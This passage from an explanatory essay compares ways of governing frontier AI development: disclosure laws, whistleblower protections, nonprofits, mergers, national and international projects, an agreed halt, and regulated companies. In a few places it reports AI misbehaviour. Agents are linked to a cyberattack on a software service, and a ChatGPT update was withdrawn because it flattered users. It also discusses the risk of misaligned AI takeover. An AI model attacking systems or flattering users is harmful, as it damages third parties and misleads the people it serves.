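Outsiders have also discovered incidents that a company hadn't reported. According to Hindustan Times, a coalition of AI researchers said in September that it had found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to a cyberattack on a popular software service in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Investigations like this work best when a model leaves traces on someone else's computers, and they reveal much less about an unsafe experiment that stays inside the company.

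State laws make some disclosures compulsory, so the public depends less on leaks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is one result of these laws. A company that breaks a published promise can now be fined as well as criticized, though the framework doesn't show that OpenAI's models became safer.

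### Protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something illegal. "Right to Warn" argued that this leaves a gap, because much of what worries AI staff isn't against the law. An engineer might learn, for example, that her company tested a model for three days when her colleagues had recommended three weeks. If no law or binding promise sets a minimum, she may have nothing illegal to report. But if the company has published a framework that promises three weeks, and a law requires it to follow that framework, the same facts could be evidence of a violation. Disclosure rules therefore strengthen whistleblowers' protection, and their reports help the state enforce those rules.

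California's law also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the company's response. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover the whole country, but News Anyway still described it as a proposal in May 2026.

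Legal protection can't prevent every harm to people who speak out. News Anyway, which is not a strong source, reports that a recruiter told a former safety researcher that several companies had unspecified "concerns" about her. She would find it very hard to prove that this was retaliation. The same article describes the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that offers anonymous reporting channels, legal help and contacts with journalists. The number of people approaching it had reportedly tripled since early 2025.

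The special protection in California's law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify, even though he could see as much of the danger as someone on a safety team. He could still use the state's general protection for reporting a crime or a broken rule, but Coxon's warning was that companies were endangering everyone without breaking any rules.

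## Commercial development compared with the alternatives

Staff, directors and critics can change what a company does, but companies still decide how frontier AI develops. Governments could change that by building AI themselves or jointly with other countries, leaving the work to a nonprofit, letting today's companies merge, or agreeing to halt development. As a middle course, they could keep the companies and give a regulator power over them. Nobody has tried most of these options with frontier AI, so the entries below are rough judgements.

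| Option | Speed | Pressure to cut safety | Security against theft | Concentration of power | Public accountability | Spread of benefits | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Fast | Strong | Uneven | Moderate | Weak | Wide, for paying customers | Already exists |
| Nonprofit developer | Slow without investors | Depends on its rivals | Limited by money | Low unless it leads | Weak | Wide if it publishes | Low at the frontier |
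| Fewer companies | Unclear | Weaker | Probably better | High | Weak | Narrower | Antitrust law stands in the way |
| National project | Unclear | Strong if other states race | Better, but a bigger target | Very high | Elected leaders, secret work | The state decides | Possible in a crisis |
| International laboratory | Unclear | Weaker if it has no rivals | Harder with more members | Shared between states | Indirect | Set by treaty | Low |
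| Agreed halt | Very slow | Weak | Fewer new models to steal | Low for developers, higher for inspectors | Indirect | Existing models only | Very low today |
| Regulated companies | Somewhat slower | Weaker | Minimum standards | Moderate | Better | Wide | Moderate |

### What companies do well

Companies are very good at raising money. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of US economic output. That share of today's US economy would be about $120 billion, and OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026. Companies can therefore pay for a project of that size without asking a legislature for the money. People who think AI is already moving too fast would count this as a disadvantage.

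Companies also have millions of users, who find faults that testers miss. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of a million. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then hold ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update despite its own testers' doubts, then withdrew it within days because users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything.

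Users are much less help with the worst dangers. Someone who gets useful advice on making a weapon won't report it, and a company can't learn from a disaster that nobody survives.

Having several developers also spreads power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very powerful AI, points out that rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct. For instance, they could discover that a company had secretly trained its AI to serve one person. Rivals also have to sell their best systems to keep up with each other, so the rest of the world gets access to those systems.

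Customers pay for reliability, so competition can reward some safety work. Forethought adds that this happens only if customers want safer systems and can recognise them.

### Where the commercial case is weakest

Customers pay for safety that protects themselves. A criminal who uses AI to break into hospitals also wants a reliable model, and the hospitals have no say in the sale. Liability could make a developer pay for such harm, but only up to what the developer owns. If a company worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a fifth of their losses. Even if courts worked perfectly, liability would therefore give developers too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

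Commercial developers also find it hard to wait, because they may depend on new models for most of their revenue, as Anthropic does. A government laboratory or a well-funded nonprofit could spend a year studying one model without losing its income. A company could do this only if its customers stayed, its investors were patient, or its rivals had to wait too.

Investors who can't outvote the founders can still influence them by attaching conditions to their money, as Amazon did with OpenAI. Founders who need that money have to listen. The public has no comparable influence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between one and ten people might control a superintelligence built by a company under current conditions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence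 Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt.

Commercial development therefore works best when faults are common, visible and repairable, and its weaknesses matter most when a fault is rare, hidden and disastrous for people who never bought the product. How people weigh these strengths and weaknesses will largely depend on how dangerous they expect AI to become.

### What OpenAI's history shows about nonprofits

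OpenAI tried to avoid commercial pressure by starting as a nonprofit. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. It capped the first investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. In December 2024, OpenAI said it now needed so much funding that investors wanted ordinary shares. It removed the profit caps when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

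OpenAI had an interest in making each change look unavoidable, but the figures support its claim about money. The donations its founders announced in 2015 came to less than 1% of what investors provided in March 2026. No charity regularly raises as much as those investors provided. A nonprofit that wants to stay at the frontier would probably need funding from a government or commercial investors, and either would want some control in return.

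OpenAI's history doesn't show that a nonprofit must become a company, because OpenAI chose to compete for the lead in the most expensive kind of AI research. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, develops smaller models and publishes them with their training data. It has remained a nonprofit, but it isn't a frontier developer and can't replace one.

Nonprofit status doesn't remove the wish to win either. A nonprofit that believes its own AI would be safer than anyone else's has a reason to hurry, even if nobody profits from it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger comes from how much a team minds losing, and people who think they are saving the world may mind a great deal. A nonprofit may also depend on a few rich donors, who can be as demanding as shareholders.

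### Fewer and larger companies

Merging AI companies would remove rivals without making the government a developer. Economic models suggest that if firms share a fixed pool of resources, they race less when there are fewer of them. A merged company could also protect one set of secrets instead of several. But customers would lose their choice of supplier, and a government might hesitate to switch off a dangerous model if every hospital and bank depended on it.

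A merger would also weaken employees' influence over their company. In 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs, but researchers at the country's only frontier developer would have nowhere comparable to go. Job candidates also couldn't reward good safety practices by choosing one developer over another, so the race to the top that Amodei describes would be much weaker.

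Without legal protection, a merged company might not remain the only developer for long. Forethought argues that a market can support a second developer if total revenue is more than twice the cost of development. Suppose development costs $100 billion a year and customers spend $250 billion. A newcomer that took half of the market would receive $125 billion in revenue and make a profit. Price competition would reduce that revenue, but such large profits would attract challengers.

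Antitrust law is another obstacle, and governments would have to decide that safety justified an exception. They could then limit the merged company's power by making it sell cheap access to its models. Forethought also suggests that governments could require a leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. That would keep rivals close behind and so restore some of the competition that the merger was meant to remove.

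### A national project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. Such a project would bring together the country's best researchers and chips, but it could be slower than the companies, because large government programmes tend to be bureaucratic and a single project would try fewer ideas.

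If the project did move faster, it might have more time for safety. For example, if pooling chips increased the American lead over China from seven months to twelve, the project could pause for almost a year before the final and most dangerous steps. But China might pool its own chips in response, and American politicians might refuse to pause a project they had created to beat China.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the plan would provoke an attack. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily watch and missiles could reach. Putting the computers underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre. Many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, which would make secrets even harder to keep. All three authors had connections to commercial AI. Hendrycks advised xAI, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led Scale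 AI, which sells training data to AI developers.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two assumptions behind a national race and argues that they are reasons not to race. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If so, China would have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. An AI that could defeat any army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

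A country would have to overcome all three dangers to benefit from winning. If it had a 70% chance of overcoming each one, independently of the others, its chance of overcoming all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Its overall chance of benefiting would be lower still, because a rival might win first. The 70% is only an illustration, since Katzke and Futerman give no overall estimate.

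They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. With invented numbers, the results for one country could be:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country can expect 4p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from racing. It should hold back when p is above one half. Inspections can therefore change its decision by making it more confident that its rival will hold back. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would then be worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than 4p, so confidence alone wouldn't change the country's decision.

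The argument is convincing against people who want to race for military dominance. It is weaker against those who expect AI to strengthen a country gradually, as electricity did, because neither side would then have as strong a reason to attack. It also creates a problem for commercial development, because if superintelligence would be decisive, a foreign government might feel as threatened by a company's data centre as by a state laboratory.

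A national project would concentrate power even without a war. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company. A government that built its own AI would have no supplier that could refuse. Voters could remove the government, but they would have trouble judging work they weren't allowed to see. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its legal limits once it was powerful enough.

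The government could offer good protection against spies without owning the laboratory. It could require strong security at several companies and help them provide it. Forethought concludes, very tentatively, that a single Western project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought also puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI below 10%, and acknowledges that many people put it higher. Someone who thought a takeover was much more likely might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

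### What the Manhattan Project can teach

The Manhattan Project shows that a government can assemble scientists and money quickly for a dangerous technology, and that researchers on a state project can take an extreme risk seriously. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead.

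Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Even 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. But physicists could calculate how a fire in the atmosphere would start, and nobody can calculate the risk from AI in the same way. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement about the whole technology rather than a calculation for one test.

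The project's record on stopping and secrecy is less encouraging. The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb, but continued after Germany surrendered. Spies passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) note that the American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949, and that an arms race followed.

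The comparison also fails because the physicists had to build one kind of weapon and could tell when they had succeeded, whereas AI developers keep improving a general tool that businesses want to use every day. A secret project would therefore either deny people most of the benefits or have to share its models, which would make them harder to protect.

A government could also build AI without trying to replace the companies. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed. Such a project could encourage private developers to be more careful. The article says Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea. A modest public project would also give a government its own experts, who could check what companies tell it.

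### An international laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared AI project. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its members pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. It publishes its results and does no military work. CERN shows that governments can run an expensive scientific project together for decades, even when some of them distrust each other.

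But CERN's members have little to lose by sharing particle physics. Discovering a new particle doesn't help one member win a war or take over another's industries. CERN also spends less than $2 billion a year, so OpenAI's March 2026 funding round would have paid for more than 60 years of its work. An AI laboratory would need far more money from its members, and each would have to give up control of something it might want to keep.

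Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes a better comparison, because satellite communications were both commercially and strategically valuable. Intelsat, an international organisation, built and owned a global satellite system. Forethought adds that it later lost ground to other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables, and became a private company in 2001, after the end of the Cold War rivalry that had motivated the United States. Even this success took four years to negotiate, from the start of talks on its permanent agreements in 1969 until they took effect in 1973. That is about as long as the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2026.

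Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design for an AI project on Intelsat. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

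The design has controls besides voting. The members would split up the encrypted weights so that no country could use them alone, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits, even if they didn't join. This could spread the benefits more widely than companies do now.

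The project would still pay one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would also fund training runs three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise carry out. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but considers the ability to stop and start development worth it. The tradeoff would not be worth it if the members disagreed about when to stop, or if China, which could join but not as a founder, treated the project as a hostile alliance.

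Forethought tentatively calls this international project the best feasible option, while its earlier work tentatively opposed a single Western project. Several governments would share control of the international project, unlike the Western one. Shared control matters if Forethought's *AGI and World Government* is right that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, because the countries' votes could then shape how the world is governed. It is hard to imagine the United States accepting a veto by even four other countries while it thinks it can win alone.

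### An agreed halt

Proposals for a halt have become much more detailed. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later draft by Scher and colleagues sets out how much computing power people could use, who would check their use, and when a halt might end.

Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

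The agreement would also restrict research, though its designers admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer wouldn't need approval. A limit on chips would therefore stop working unless research also slowed.

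The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only after researchers had years of success in making AI safe and agreed on methods that work. They acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom.

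AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, would slow companies down instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a verified deal under which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly over many years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others would keep training and selling models, but in data centres that both the United States and China could inspect, and under a limit on capabilities that rose at the same rate for everyone.

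In the mid-2030s, developers would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that this can work, because the first such AIs might be uncontrollable or unable to solve the problem. The most important disagreement between the two plans is probably whether people can get honest safety research from an AI they don't fully trust.

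Astral Codex Ten expresses more concern about a halt that lasts too long. Arms agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Plan A is therefore designed to finish within about a decade of the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox, of 80,000 Hours, add that the plan would still allow extraordinary economic growth. That forecast makes the plan attractive to people who want AI's benefits soon, but the forecast is only as reliable as the scenario's assumptions about how AI would transform the economy.

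Cheating is a problem for both plans. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheating country would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with the rest. But if a country had two million advanced chips, the missing 1.5% would be 30,000, and DeepSeek reported using about 2,000 to train the model R1 was based on. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share.

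Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armies want the capabilities it would ban, and because countries couldn't verify that others had stopped. They think countries will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one tried to build superintelligence alone, others would disrupt its training with spies or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

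A government can use sabotage without a treaty, but it needs good intelligence about its rival's progress. If it overestimated that progress, it might attack without cause, and if it underestimated it, it might attack too late. Inspections would reduce both errors. This strategy also resembles the proposed halt, because Scher and colleagues would let members disrupt dangerous projects if sanctions failed. The two strategies differ mostly on whether countries should agree on the limits beforehand.

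A lack of political will is the main obstacle to a halt. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted one. Amodei called stopping "infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay on pacing, although he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement isn't politically possible today and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

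### Companies under a strong regulator

A regulated market would keep the money and variety that companies bring, while letting the government stop a dangerous model. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Frontier models would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research.

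In June, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block a model's deployment. Lifland reports that in November Amodei extended the proposal to training and internal use. This closes a large gap, because a company could otherwise use a model blocked from deployment to build the next one. Lifland has doubts about giving the government this power but prefers it to letting companies judge their own work.

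Aviation shows the promise and the limits of this approach. Manufacturers and airlines compete hard, and flying is still very safe. But the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which Boeing had developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator that depends on a company for expertise can miss what the company overlooks. This is a serious danger in AI, where the companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models.

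Amodei also warns that under fixed rules, requirements of little value could take up 95% of a company's compliance work while some of the biggest risks aren't covered. He says Anthropic has seen this problem repeatedly with its own voluntary framework. But giving a regulator more freedom to adapt also makes it easier for a government to punish companies it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that danger easy to imagine. Amodei would limit the regulator's power to the four named risks and add safeguards against political favouritism.

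Fixed costs partly support the suspicion that large companies want rules to keep smaller ones out. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its late-2026 rate, but half the revenue of a new company that brings in $40 million. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the tests, although a large company might still lobby for tests that suit its own methods.

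A rule that keeps some newcomers out could still make development safer, since in economic models more competitors often lead to more racing. But the public would then face higher prices and more concentrated power. Whether a particular rule mainly protects the public or the incumbents depends partly on whom it slows down. A fixed licence fee hardly affects Anthropic or OpenAI, whereas a power to block training could stop their next model.
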